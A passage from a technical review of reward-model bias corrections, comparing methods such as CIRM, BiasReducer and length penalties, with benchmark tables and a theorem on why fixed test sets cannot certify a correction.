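| | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 32.8 |
| | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 38.6 |
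| | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 22.8 |
| | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20.4 |

SteerRM removed a little under a third of the gap and lost about one point on Normal. The simpler corrections gain on Hard and lose on Easy. A successful correction should lose some accuracy on Easy, since a biased model gets some of those comparisons right only because the better answer also has the more elaborate style. Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM's stable Easy scores as an advantage, but CIRM avoids the trade-off on this benchmark largely by changing very little.

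The length regression nearly closed the gap for GRM but overcorrected FsfairX, which ended up favouring plain answers. One likely reason is that the regression pools answers to different prompts, while best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested the method on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between score and length, pooled across prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models all ended up penalising length, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school maths, all five models ended up favouring longer answers.

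Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to label training data for DPO. With CIRM, both the ordinary and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates rose in three of four combinations of policy and reward model. Reduced bias can't easily explain the gains with FsfairX, which picked the longer answer in 63.2% of training pairs before the edit and 63.4% after it.

Sun and colleagues conclude that editing activations requires a sparse autoencoder, because their cruder alternative badly damaged the reward models. That alternative subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every answer, including those with no formatting to remove, so it may have shifted the activations of plain answers to values that never occurred in training. Fein and colleagues subtract only as much of a direction as each answer contains, and their edits worked without a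 sparse autoencoder.

BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, edits the weights that turn the final representation into a score:

1. A version of a sparse autoencoder learns one number for each of several named features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Rewritten answers teach it which way each number should move.
2. For each feature $a$, the method finds the direction $C_a$ in which the reward model's representation varies with that number.
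3. It adjusts the weights along this direction:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a.$$

4. For a new set of prompts and answers, it ranks the features by how much they influence the scores and applies the most important edits. This step doesn't require knowing which answers people prefer.

If $C_a$ and $p$ point the same way and $\lambda = \alpha$, BiasReducer gives exactly the same scores as the edit by Fein and colleagues, because changing the weights along a direction is equivalent to changing the representation. BiasReducer differs mainly in how it finds the direction and in choosing the features to suit the data.

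Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Fine-tuning the same models with RRM, an earlier method, brought accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard to 56.8%.

The gains on RM-Bench-Hard and Arena-StyleConflict may include some overcorrection, because a reward model can score well on both tests by penalizing long or elaborate answers. That could explain part of InternLM2-7B's rise from 51% to 70% on Arena-StyleConflict. BiasReducer's rule for choosing $\lambda$ also allows for overcorrection. It picks the edit that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a set amount, and that edit may go past the point where the bias disappears. Scores on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons would help show whether the models were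 overcorrected.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}.$$

The study used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares no penalty with a penalty of 8. TriviaQA questions require short factual answers in the model's own words, while MMLU questions are multiple choice. The third row gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

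| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answer has higher confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | no change | no change |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these changes and considered the penalty a success.

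Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution, meaning that once length was penalised, the policy gained more reward by sounding confident, which reward models also score highly. A simpler possibility is that hedges add words, so a length penalty could remove them even if the reward model scored hedged and confident answers equally. Repeating the experiment with a reward model edited to stop penalising hedges would distinguish the two explanations.

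The penalty was also much stronger than the bias it was meant to correct. Among answers to the same prompt, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores correlate only weakly with length. With λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens added 2.7 points, more than the same reward model adds on average for a list in a how-to guide. The experiment therefore shows the side effects of a heavy length penalty, and a correction that exactly cancelled the bias might do less harm.

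Other features can also vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. The GRPO runs showed no significant change in sycophancy, although a length penalty might be expected to encourage it by favoring these shorter answers. In one experiment by Shinoda and colleagues, adding a length penalty to GRM's scores raised the average number of exclamation marks in Gemma's answers from 0.50 to 0.66. The increase could be chance, because the same penalty had no such effect with FsfairX and the test used only the small MT-Bench set of questions.

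### Why a fixed test set can't certify a fix

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can guarantee that a correction has worked. A correction that succeeds, one that replaces one bias with another, and one that overcorrects can all produce identical results on the test set, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

The reason is that training changes the policy's own answers, in which features may go together differently than they do in the test set. The proof uses a simplified case that makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the features of the starting policy's answers follow a bell curve centred on zero with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights $c$. After training with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the average features of the best policy are

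$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\, c.$$

Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points per standard deviation of length and 0.05 per standard deviation of confidence. With $\beta = 0.1$, average confidence after training is $\rho + 0.5$ standard deviations, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features in the starting policy's answers. If a developer removes the length bonus before training, average confidence is 0.5 standard deviations.

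| Correlation in the starting policy | Confidence with the length bonus | Confidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The reward model, the edit and every test-set score are the same in all three rows. In the first row, longer answers tend to be less confident, perhaps because they have room for caveats, so the length bonus was lowering confidence and removing it raises confidence. By the same calculation, if a policy's longer answers are also more accurate, removing the length bonus makes its answers less accurate.

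The theorem assumes that training reaches the best policy under the drift penalty, and that the test answers don't come from the policy under training. It shows that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. A better score on a fixed test is still evidence for a correction, but it can't rule out a harmful side effect.

The remedy is to optimise a policy against both the original and the corrected reward model, then compare the results. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the outcomes can be told apart by measuring the change in true quality and in the features that the correction wasn't meant to affect. This half of the theory is almost true by definition, since they define the outcomes by those changes. Its value is as a practical checklist:

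- Run best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Measure length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.
- Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because a change in spread acts like a change in $\beta$.
- If quality falls, try the correction at partial strength. An improvement at some lower strength means that the original was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is removing something useful.

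Even a bias correction that passes its tests could affect a feature that nobody measured. True quality is also hard to measure for advice and essays, where developers most need reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on correcting these biases and found none that reported enough to meet this standard. Five showed a loss of true quality in at least one setting, including the paper by Fein and colleagues, which shares several authors with the review. Twelve others showed that a policy improved but didn't measure enough possible side effects, and the remaining 13 didn't measure a policy's true quality at all. Most of the papers predate the standard, so it isn't surprising that they don't meet it, but their success is still less certain than their benchmark scores suggest.

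### BiasReducer after training

BiasReducer comes closer to this standard than most methods, because Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two policies from different families, with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B as reward models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, and lower scores are better for verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
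|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training with the original reward model made the answers longer and more sycophantic. The edits kept both policies close to their original length, reduced sycophancy and did not lower judged quality. These results are encouraging and cover two of the three features that Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring.

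The definition of substitution fits the Llama result awkwardly because Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an untargeted bias as a redirection, even an improvement. If sycophancy was not one of the edited features, less sycophancy with unchanged quality would count as a "neutral" bias substitution, although most developers would welcome it. The lower sycophancy scores don't contradict the finding that agreement is hard to change with a linear edit, because they don't show whether the policies became less willing to agree with users who were right.

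The main results don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty. With the edited reward model, average length was 14% lower for Qwen and 8% lower for Llama than with the original, compared with a 17% reduction in the length-penalty experiment, so a similar side effect is possible. Claude's quality scores might not reflect it, since a judge that favours confident answers could give a high score to a concise, confident error. A direct test would be to run TriviaQA on the policies trained with the original and edited reward models and ask for a confidence rating with each answer.
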